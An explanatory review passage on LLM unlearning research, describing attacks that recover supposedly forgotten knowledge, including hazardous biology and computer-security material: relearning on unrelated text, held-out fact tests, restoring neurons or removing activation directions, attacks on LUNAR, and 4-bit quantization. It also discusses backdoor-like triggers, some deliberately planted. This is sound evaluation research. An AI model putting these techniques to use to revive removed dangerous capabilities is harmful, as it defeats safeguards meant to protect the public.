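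Fine-tuning results are useful even for hosted models that outsiders cannot train. In tests by Che and colleagues, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack did for 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute did for 60 of them. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what an undiscovered prompt might extract. The evidence comes from variants of a single Llama model, and the pattern did not generalize well to a different test of biological knowledge.

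### Training on text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on text that left out the answers, a method they call benign relearning. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, directly or through a provider, but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set.

One experiment used a copy of Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, that had learned the TOFU authors. Gradient ascent had then made it forget ten of them. The relearning text was about those ten authors but named only one book by each, and the test asked for their other books. One of these was *Le Petit Sultan*, by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning it gave the correct title, but after 48 steps it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of *Promise by the Seine*, the one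 book of his that the relearning text named.

The team then trained plain Phi-1.5, which had never seen these authors, on the same text. It produced none of the missing titles at any of four checkpoints. A model given 30 steps of unlearning succeeded for 10% to 40% of the authors, depending on how long the relearning lasted. Success rates exceeded 70% after brief unlearning and fell with more unlearning.

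The rates are imprecise because there were only ten authors, so 40% means four of them. Near misses also counted as failures, such as "The Whispering Heart" for *The Whisper of Hearts*. But a model is very unlikely to invent the exact words *Le Petit Sultan*, so even a few successes show that some information had survived.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment on copyrighted text. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to memorise eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then applied five unlearning methods. For the relearning text, they had GPT-4 write about a thousand words of general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with nothing taken from the paragraphs. They then gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and scored how closely its continuations matched the book, from 0 to 1 for a perfect match. The original model scored 0.84.

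| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain loss | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

SCRUB alternates between moving away from the original model's predictions on the forget set and staying close to them on the retain set. As a control, the team trained a Llama-2 model that had not memorised the paragraphs on the relearning text. It scored 0.14 both before and after this training, so it learned nothing about the wording from the text. With 0.14 as the baseline, relearning restored about 91% of the original model's memorisation in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 83% with NPO and 43% with SCRUB. Fifteen passages are too few to rank the methods, but the difference between 0.14 and 0.78 is far too large to be due to chance.

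Their WMDP results are harder to interpret. They gathered public articles related to 15 of the questions, had GPT-4 write general background from them, and used GPT-4 again to filter out any answers. They then asked the model 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model graded each response from 1 to 10. With Zephyr-7B, unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average grade from 5.92 to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. When NPO was used for unlearning instead, relearning raised the average from 1.29 to 4.97.

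The relearned gradient-ascent model scored higher than the original, and so did the relearned Llama-3-8B, at 4.0 compared with 3.69. A model cannot recover more than it once had, so part of the gain must come from something else, such as better style or the new background material. The unlearned models often produced strings of repeated fragments, so a return to fluent English would also raise their scores. Hu and colleagues report controls for the invented authors and the Harry Potter passages, but none for WMDP.

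Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem of fluency. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 24.7%. Relearning on gibberish left it at 25.1%, while relearning on relevant background raised it to 47.8%. The RMU model also improved on multiple-choice questions, from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model. The scores for its written answers hardly changed, from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of these answers were one token repeated. The scores rose to 4.84 only after the team set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before relearning, which requires access to the weights and knowing which layer to reset. A tester who used only one kind of question would have reached the wrong conclusion about this model.

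To find out why harmless text works, Hu and colleagues built a toy example. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorise long strings of common first names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. They then made the model unlearn those strings until it never produced the pair. Next, they trained it on the same strings, each cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never followed. If the pair had occurred seven times, the model produced "Mark" again in all 100 test cases after 17 steps. The rate was 23% with three occurrences and zero with one.

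This fits how the unlearning losses work. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the ones before it, but nothing in either loss breaks the link between one part of a text and another. If later training makes the first part likely again, the second part may return too.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form

These experiments seem to show that text on the same topic revives forgotten knowledge. *BLUR*, a 2025 benchmark from several members of the same team, seemed to confirm this. It ranks relearning texts by how closely they relate to the forgotten subject, with the meaningless filler text *Lorem ipsum* at the bottom. Models recovered more knowledge after training on more closely related texts.

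Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that comparison. The texts differ in length, and because *BLUR* trains for one pass through each, a longer text produces more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every text for the same number of steps and took the highest score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, training on *Lorem ipsum* worked about as well as training on a description of Harry Potter.

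The Harry Potter score measures how much a model's answers overlap in wording with the original model's. A model would therefore score higher just by writing normal sentences again, regardless of what it knows. This may be why training on filler text appeared to undo the unlearning of Harry Potter, when training on gibberish had not improved multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP.

Their main experiment gives better evidence because it separates the topic of the relearning data from its form and includes a control. They took a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors and made it forget ten, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The other contained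 questions worded like the test questions, also asking for full names, but about different authors whom the model was meant to remember.

To measure the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, Yoon and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, $d(s_1,s_2)$, and divide by the length of the longer sentence:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

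A score of 1 means the sentences are identical. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

With all three unlearning methods, training on same-form questions about different authors brought back more forgotten names than training on the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form questions restored names within a few updates, while training on the same authors restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but the same-form questions fully restored them. A comparison model trained only on the other 190 authors scored 0% with both relearning sets at every checkpoint up to 47 steps, so the names that came back must have been in the unlearned models' weights.

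The same-topic set's failure is surprising because the set contains the names. One of its answers gives Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, and the test question is which author was born there, but neither the comparison model nor the model with 50 steps of gradient ascent learned to answer.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into two parts. The template is the wording that many answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and the keyword is the name itself. They track the ratio

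$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on those tokens, which is high when the model finds them unlikely. The ratio rises during unlearning, so gradient ascent spends much of its effort on making the standard phrases unlikely and suppresses the names less. Relearning on questions about other authors restores the phrases, and the names follow. When the team reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1 and, after 50 steps of unlearning, relearning no longer brought the names back.

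The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of sentence form. Both the test questions and the same-form questions ask the model to go from a description to a name, while most of the same-topic questions go from a name to some other detail. The model could therefore be recovering the names because of the wording or because it has practised going from descriptions to names. Thoroughly rephrasing the same-form questions while still asking for names would help to distinguish these explanations.

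This changes how to read the earlier results, but the topic of the relearning text still matters. Hu and colleagues tried several relearning texts in their toy example. English names that ended in "Anthony" brought back "Mark" every time. A list of women's names, which has the same form but lacks the key word "Anthony", did so 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony", which has the key word but not the form, did so 9% of the time, the same as gibberish. The form and the key word together therefore worked far better than either alone.

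Results on WMDP give more support to topic as the explanation. When Hu and colleagues supplied the biology and security background in German, accuracy still reached 43.8%, close to the 47.8% for English. German sentences share little surface form with English questions, so shared wording cannot explain most of that gain. Form may matter more in TOFU than for knowledge from scientific papers because TOFU's answers are short and uniform. Yoon and colleagues did their main work on TOFU, with a model from 2023.

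Because of this finding, a company that sells fine-tuning can't rely on screening customers' training data for the people or subjects the model was made to forget. A file of questions about unrelated people would pass that screen and could still bring the forgotten names back.

### Held-out facts

Topic and form both concern which training text works best. Deeb and Roger designed their test to settle whether the knowledge was still there at all. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should look no different, apart from random variation, from those that would have resulted if the other year had been correct. In symbols,

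$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterward. The quantity $I$, called mutual information, measures how much one can learn about $Y$ by examining the weights. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, so the test estimates it by attack.

The tester first collects independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, does not help anyone guess the others, such as the year *Pac-Man* came out. Next, the tester randomly divides the facts into a set $T$ for the attacker and a set $V$ for the test, and makes the model unlearn both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on $T$ alone, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on $V$.

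If unlearning has only trained the model to withhold such facts, training on $T$ should weaken that behavior, and the facts in $V$ should come back too. If the facts in $V$ are gone from the weights, training on $T$ cannot restore them. The attacker can therefore train for much longer than in an ordinary relearning test without accidentally teaching the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger built three sets of facts that Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. The first contains twentieth-century events and their years. The second uses MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and assigns whole groups of subjects to either $T$ or $V$. For the third, they filtered WMDP to remove duplicates and questions that draw on the same information, which cut 3,260 biology and security questions to 785. In each case, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions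 and the tester used 157 others.

The study tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. The strength of each was set so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used facts stated as plain sentences in several wordings, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. This difference in format helps check whether the model has forgotten the fact itself or only a particular wording of it.

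For every method and all three sets, accuracy on $V$ came back to at least 88% of the original level. That figure is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The paper's abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the 88% is relative to the original model's score after the same extra training. This comparison is fairer because training on $T$ may also make the original model better at multiple-choice questions.

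The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% after the extra training and the unlearned model scores 70%, the recovery rate is 87.5%. But a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. Subtracting 25% from both models' scores lowers the recovery rate from 87.5% to 82%. Deeb and Roger also tried six learning rates and six training lengths and reported the best results on the test questions, which slightly favours the attack. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

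Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, training on $T$ still brought back most of the forgotten years. Gradient ascent without any retain loss often failed in the same way, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why these methods fail to remove facts.

The test depends on the facts being independent of each other. That is plausible for the years of unrelated events, but less so for academic questions that a model can partly reason out. For the same reason, the design works for facts but not for broad abilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which nobody could divide into parts where knowing one does not help with the others.

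### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

A fourth set, Random Birthdays, gave the opposite result. Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random years of birth and fine-tuned Llama on the pairs before unlearning. Here they could check directly whether $T$ and $V$ were independent, by taking a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and training it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ never exceeded 31.2%, about what guessing would be expected to give in the best of many runs.

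The attack recovered most of the birthdays after unlearning with RMU. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing would produce a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods left little that the attack could recover. Both methods had failed on every set of facts from pretraining.

To check whether the attack can recover hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger trained Llama on birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so that the knowledge had to go into the first half. They then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays, which could hide the knowledge but could not delete it. Accuracy on those birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover birthdays hidden this way, but it might still miss facts that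 are each hidden in a separate place.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. A fact from pretraining has usually appeared in many documents and contexts, so the model may have stored it in several ways, and an unlearning method may reach only some of them. In contrast, the model learns an invented birthday after pretraining, from a short period of training on similar sentences. Gradient difference runs much the same training in reverse and may undo most of its effect.

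The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a single data set, and an earlier version of the paper found the reverse. In that version, the data set listed a few names twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the facts. The result changed after a reviewer's question led the pair to find and remove the duplicates. Such a small flaw should not matter much if the explanation is simply that fine-tuned facts are shallow.

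In the experiments on harmless text, the TOFU authors and the memorised Harry Potter paragraphs had also entered the models through late fine-tuning, yet they came back readily. This may be because the facts were linked. Each sentence in a novel connects to the next, and an author's books share a biography, whereas a random birthday has no such links. Wording may also matter. Deeb and Roger unlearned each birthday in several phrasings, similar to the rewording that stopped names from returning in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. But Deeb and Roger also reworded the facts from pretraining, and those came back, so varied wording cannot be the full explanation.

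Someone choosing an unlearning method may rely on a test that is too easy. TOFU adds its facts by fine-tuning, so a method that passes on it may still fail on what a model learned in pretraining, the source of hazardous knowledge and most personal data. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts.

The models in these four studies all date from 2023 or 2024. In a 2026 preprint, researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia fine-tuned deployed models on one author's books, and the models then reproduced memorised text by other authors. The training material thus differed from the recovered text, much as $T$ and $V$ contain different facts. But ordinary safety training, rather than unlearning, had suppressed the text, so the result is no evidence about how well any unlearning method works.

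## Tests that look inside the model and alter it

Training a model further always leaves some doubt about what the new text taught it. Someone with the weights can avoid most of that doubt by changing the model directly, for example by cancelling part of the signal between its layers or by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Such changes add almost no information about viruses or computer security, so if the right answers come back, the model must already have held most of what it needs to produce them.

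In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach with published models that had unlearned the computer-security material in WMDP. They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to leave the knowledge in the weights but hide it, and the hiding takes two forms.

### Neurons, layers and directions

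Each layer adds its own results to the list of numbers it receives from the layer before. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Part of each layer consists of thousands of neurons, small units that each compute one number from the stream, the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the product to the stream:

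$$h' = h+\sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the stream before and after a layer's neurons act, $a_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its output vector. Only the activation depends on the text, so each neuron can push the stream forwards or backwards along a single line, by varying amounts.

"Direction" here has its geometric meaning. A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and a list of 4,096 numbers, the length of an activation list in Llama-3-8B, is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher feeds the network many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is the network's cat direction.

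To remove a direction $d$ of length one, a tester measures how far the stream extends along it and subtracts that part:

$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

If the stream is (3, 4, 100) and $d$ is (0, 0, 1), the result is (3, 4, 0). The components at right angles to $d$ do not change.

A single neuron rarely holds a whole fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to remove the hacking tool would also damage the answer about the Bible, and other neurons would still carry part of the fact about the tool. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

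### A low score with the right answer still on top

The study tested 23 checkpoints (saved versions of models) on WMDP's computer-security questions. On the standard test, in which the model picks a letter, accuracy fell toward the guessing rate while general performance held up, according to the news site Infobae, so the unlearning had worked by the usual criteria.

Shone and Dunlap then scored the same questions without the answer letters. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each possible answer, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct text still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

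The two tests can disagree because a model that knows the answer must still read four options, match one of them to what it knows and produce the corresponding letter. Unlearning may break any of these steps. A test without letters is also a fairer check of a model that gives the same letter every time, as Diamant and colleagues' SimNPO model seemed to do.

Chance cannot explain the result if guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues measured 44% for Zephyr-7B on these questions before unlearning, or about 870 right answers. A model with a similar starting score would need to rank the right text first on more than 435 of those 870, whereas random choice would give about 220. However, the 14 checkpoints are not independent confirmations, because Shone and Dunlap group them into families of methods, and checkpoints made by similar methods are likely to fail in similar ways.

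### Whether a model without the knowledge could pass

The 25% baseline is right for picking letters at random, but a model that compares whole answers can score above it by using clues that have nothing to do with hacking.

Length is one of them. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if every token has probability 0.5, an answer of five tokens gets about 0.03 and an answer of twelve tokens gets about 0.0002. Testers often divide by length, which they do by averaging the logarithms:

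$$\mathrm{score}(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is an answer of $|a|$ tokens, and $a_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Dividing by length helps, but the right answer may still stand out because it repeats a phrase from the question or is the only option that reads like a sentence from a manual. Harmless knowledge about networks and programming can also rule out other options.

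The criterion adds to the problem because it counts only questions that the original model got right, and the original model could use the same clues. Suppose the original model answers 46 questions out of 100 correctly, 20 because the wording reveals the answer and 26 because it learned the subject. A model retrained from scratch without the hazardous text would also get the first 20 right, and would get about a quarter of the other 26 right by guessing. Its total would be 26.5 out of 46, or 58%. The criterion would count it as still having most of the answers, although it never learned the subject. If the wording revealed only five of the 46 answers, the figure would be about 33%.

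Running the test on a model without the knowledge would show which of these is closer to the truth. Neither Infobae nor 凤凰网 mentions such a control. If nobody has trained a suitable model, a tester could hide the question and have the model under test rank the four answers alone. Any answer it ranked first would be there because of its wording, so this would reveal clues in the wording but not those from harmless background knowledge.

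The count of 14 therefore shows that low letter scores exaggerate the forgetting, but it does not measure the share of knowledge that survived. Shone and Dunlap's experiments altering the models provide more direct evidence about that share.

### Neurons that scramble the computation

The methods with the best results on the standard test work much like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on computer-security text but stay weak on other text, as Infobae reports. Their output adds noise to the residual stream, which disrupts the calculation of the answer.

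The structure of these networks suggests how noise can do so much damage. In models such as Llama, each part of a layer first rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 10 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 100. The total length is then about 100.5, and rescaling it to 10 shrinks the useful part to about 1. Later layers receive the same information at a tenth of its normal strength, alongside a large signal that was absent during training, and they cannot use that input even if their weights are intact.

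RMU's loss rewards something very similar, because the easiest way to move the activations for all forget-set text toward one fixed vector is to detect hazardous text and apply a strong push. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares Zephyr-7B with its published RMU version and concludes that the unlearning leaves the underlying knowledge mostly intact.

Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues had drawn the comparison with backdoors in January 2025, in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They argue that unlearning ties words from the forget set to disrupted activations, so that these words act as triggers although nobody intended to plant any. One such word in an otherwise harmless question could make an unlearned model misbehave. The comparison runs the opposite way from the usual worry about backdoors, since here the trigger switches the knowledge off. (A dishonest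 developer can also plant a trigger deliberately to switch it back on.)

A backdoor of this kind accounts for several earlier results on RMU. Rephrasing a question rarely helped, because a question about viruses has to mention viruses in some form, which triggers the noise. RMU models also lost much of their harmless knowledge of nearby subjects, because those subjects use the same vocabulary. Hu and colleagues recovered fluent written answers only after they zeroed the layer that RMU had corrupted.

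Li and colleagues' linear probes found so little because a probe reads the model's activations, and on hazardous text these contain mostly noise. The noise keeps the later layers from computing the answer, so the probe can't find it, even if the weights that would compute it are unchanged. A failed probe is therefore much weaker evidence about what the model has stored than about what it computes on a given input.

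### Why benchmarks reward the scrambling

Shone and Dunlap link the backdoor-like mechanism to unlearning that generalises, lowering scores on questions beyond the training text. A developer who wants a model to unlearn computer security supplies a forget set of documents, but the questions in WMDP cover facts that may not appear in any of those documents. A method that deleted exactly the facts in the documents would leave the model able to answer most of the remaining questions, so its score would barely fall.

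An unlearning method that reacts to the subject of a text easily scores higher on the benchmark than one that erases specific information. A few neurons that respond to anything resembling computer-security text will spoil answers even on facts that the forget set, the list of data to remove, never mentioned. Infobae reports that the study makes a similar point, that a technique that truly erased dangerous information might do badly on current tests. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a finished model can completely forget security knowledge that was missing from the forget set.

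The argument depends on how much the forget set overlaps with the test questions. If the documents in the forget set covered nearly every fact in the test, precise deletion would also produce a low score. Such coverage is unlikely with 1,987 questions on a field as broad as computer security, but someone could measure it question by question.

### Answers that the model computes and then suppresses

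With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, by contrast, the model seems to reach the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, according to Infobae, and the damage extends to text unrelated to computer security.

Researchers can see a model's intermediate answer by converting the residual stream from a middle layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. For instance, the right answer may rank first after layer 20 of 32 but fourth after the last layer. Shone and Dunlap also used J-lens, a tool Anthropic released in July 2026 that translates a neuron's output vector into the words it makes more likely.

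凤凰网 reports that neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and that under TAR some became several hundred times more active. Because these neurons respond to text on any subject, strengthening them disturbs everything the model writes. This is consistent with reports that gradient ascent made models produce gibberish and that Che and colleagues' TAR model could hardly produce fluent text.

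Late suppression could also explain a result from the tests that only ask questions. When Pan and Wang asked a Llama model to reconsider its answer, accuracy nearly doubled after NPO but did not change after RMU. If an NPO model still computes the right answer and then lowers its rank, a second attempt could recover it. An RMU model whose computation breaks down earlier would have no right answer to recover. Nobody has tested this explanation by tracing the layers while the model reconsiders.

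### Restoring neurons and removing a direction

If a few overactive neurons hide the knowledge, restoring those neurons should make it accessible again. In several of the unlearned models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the correct answers that unlearning had pushed down then ranked first again, 凤凰网 reports. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae.

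The total matches Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, which each have 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). Each neuron has 12,288 weights of its own, so fifty neurons have roughly 600,000, less than 0.01% of the model's weights.

Restoring neurons to their old values might itself put some of the knowledge back, because those values come from the original model, which had the knowledge. The random-neuron control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it does not rule this out, because the important neurons might be the ones that hold the answers.

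Another measurement from the same project makes this unlikely. For 15 of 18 test facts, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase each one, according to 凤凰网. If one fact takes that many neurons to store, a few dozen can hardly store a range of answers about computer security. It is more plausible that the restored neurons caused the interference and that the answers came from the hundreds of thousands that were not restored. The comparison is rough because a model may contain spare copies of a fact, so removing the fact may take more neurons than storing it.

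Removing a direction avoids the complication because it only takes something away. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signal along a common direction on computer-security questions. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled that direction in models unlearned with the K-FADE and CUT methods, the share of questions for which the correct text ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, 凤凰网 reports. These must be shares of the questions that the original model got right, because models of this size answer only about half of the full set correctly.

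A direction in such a model is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the tester finds it by averaging the shift over many questions, without looking at which answers are right, it has no room for hundreds of separate answers. A retrained model treated in the same way would have no reason to improve by 40 points. The missing control for the wording of the answers matters less here too, because the same clues were available before and after the change. (Noise could spoil the use of such clues as well, so some of the gain may still come from them.)

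A low score on the text test is also weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge. The K-FADE and CUT models started with less than half of the answers in first place, so they were not among the 14 that seemed to have kept their knowledge. A single subtraction raised both well above the threshold. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the remaining nine checkpoints lost their knowledge.

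Inc. Russia points out in its account of the study that recovery was incomplete. The 16% to 28% that did not return may no longer be in the weights, or may be hidden in ways that a single direction does not capture.

### What an attacker would need

Restoring neurons requires the weights of both the original and the unlearned model. In much published unlearning work, the original is an open-weight model, so its weights are available. If a company released only the unlearned version of its own model, attackers would not have the original values to restore.

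An attacker can estimate the direction of the interference by comparing the unlearned model's activations on forget-set text, where the interference appears, with those on other text, where it is weak. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports a successful attack of this kind on LUNAR, a method that retrains only the matrix holding the output vectors of one layer's neurons. After this retraining, questions about the forgotten material produce activations that normally go with "I don't know". The attack reverses this redirection by adding a fixed correction to the activations. Reconstructing the correction required neither the original model nor knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed.

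The same post describes a second attack on LUNAR. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train the layers before the altered one until the signal no longer passes through the redirection. The doubts about further training apply here too, but the attack exploits the same weakness, which is that LUNAR changes one place in the network and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

Most of these ideas were already in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which Łucki and colleagues published in September 2024. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, that had gone through RMU and NPO. For RMU, removing particular directions from the activations recovered most of the hazardous abilities. So did fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject, which could not have taught the model thousands of facts. The team also tried pruning, in which they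 looked for weights that mattered to the suppression but not to the model's general ability and set them to zero.

Łucki and colleagues ran the same attacks on a model that had been trained to refuse instead, and questioned whether unlearning offers any real advantage over ordinary safety training. Li and colleagues' argument for preferring unlearning to refusals holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge. If both techniques leave the knowledge in place, unlearning can still be harder to get past by asking questions, but an attacker who has the weights faces a similar task either way.

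Shone and Dunlap extend the result to many more methods and locate the cause in particular neurons. They again tested public research checkpoints, so the results do not cover the commercial systems of 2026.

### Right letters and genuine answers

A model that regains its test score may have recovered less knowledge than the score suggests. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a set of tests published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, examined what models wrote after regaining their accuracy on WMDP. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine. In the rest, the model chose the right option but gave reasoning that contradicted it, or produced broken text.

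Some of this is to be expected from guessing, since a model that picks letters at random will get some questions right that it previously got wrong, without having a good reason for its answers. Suppose an attack raises accuracy from 27% to 50%. If fewer than half of the newly right answers are genuine, the 23-point increase represents around ten points of usable knowledge.

The same study also fine-tuned models from six unlearning methods on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and accuracy on WMDP rose for five of the six. The problems contain no virology or hacking, so their content cannot explain the rise. With gradient difference, accuracy on the broader MMLU test also rose, which suggests that the training had repaired the model in general. This explanation has less support for the other methods. The model unlearned with NPO wrote such poor text that the researchers hesitated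 to call its gains recovery.

These tests also help to rule out the explanation that unlearned models score low because they recognise a dangerous question and decline to answer. Unlearning sharply reduced refusals, so refusals are unlikely to be the cause of the low scores. The scrambling and late suppression found inside the networks explain the scores better.

These results are also a reason for caution about Shone and Dunlap's figures. Ranking the right text first is easier than explaining or applying it, and according to Infobae, their study did not measure whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Unlearning fails a privacy request if the model gets even one birthplace right, but the danger of hazardous knowledge depends on whether the model can put many facts to use. A ranking of short answers reveals little about that.

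### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

An unlearned model can also lose its forgetting without an attack. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often quantize them first, which means that they store each weight with fewer bits. Weights usually take 16 bits each. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values for each weight in a group, so the program rounds every weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid:

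$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the weight and $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.812 to 0.806 and $\Delta$ is 0.05. Dividing the two weights by 0.05 gives 16.24 and 16.12. Both round to 16, so both weights become 0.80. Rounding has therefore erased the change that unlearning made to this weight.

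In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much forgotten knowledge returns when an unlearned model's weights are rounded. They tested unlearning methods that also protect a model's usefulness, for example with a retain loss. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and this rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The attacker doesn't need the forget set, the answers or the original model. Rounding a model retrained without the forgotten text could not reveal that text, because the model's weights never held it.

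These methods use small updates and a retain loss to keep the model close to the original. This protects its other abilities, but it also means that quantization rounds most weights to the same values as in the original, which can undo the unlearning. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues more generally that most unlearning methods suppress behaviour while changing the weights very little. Staying close to the original also helps an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

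Rounding can also enlarge a small change. A weight that moves from 0.826 to 0.820 crosses a rounding boundary, so it becomes 0.85 in the original model and 0.80 in the unlearned one, a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.006. If weights are spread evenly between the grid values, a change of 0.006 crosses a boundary in about 12% of cases, and each of those weights moves by more than eight times the intended amount. Rounding therefore cancels the update in most weights and enlarges it in a few, while the average change over many weights stays the same. Part of the recovery may come from this disturbance, which could disrupt a finely balanced suppression more than it disrupts knowledge built in by long training.

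Rounding weights to a finer grid undoes much less of the unlearning. Over the same range, 8 bits allow 256 values instead of 16, so the step shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.003. The weights 0.812 and 0.806 then round to values two steps apart, and the unlearning update largely survives.

*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* repeated the 4-bit test with another benchmark and another family of models, and again the suppressed knowledge returned while the models stayed useful. The knowledge also returned after magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save space. Magnitude pruning differs from the pruning in Łucki and colleagues' attack, where the testers searched for the weights responsible for the suppression. The project was its author's first safety research, done for a course, so it is modest support for the original result.

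Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy that follows from their explanation. It uses a larger learning rate so that weights move far enough to round to a different grid value, which always happens when a weight moves by more than a full step. Larger changes put more of the model's other knowledge at risk. To limit that risk, the method updates only the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. Methods that train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs should also resist rounding, because the new weights do not lie close to the original ones.

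Surviving quantization is only weak evidence that unlearning is robust, however. A method that makes a few neurons fire 100 times more strongly on hazardous text may change their weights by many quantization steps, in which case the interference would remain after rounding. But anyone who found the direction of that interference could still remove it.

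## Unlearning with a hidden switch, and other ways to steer it

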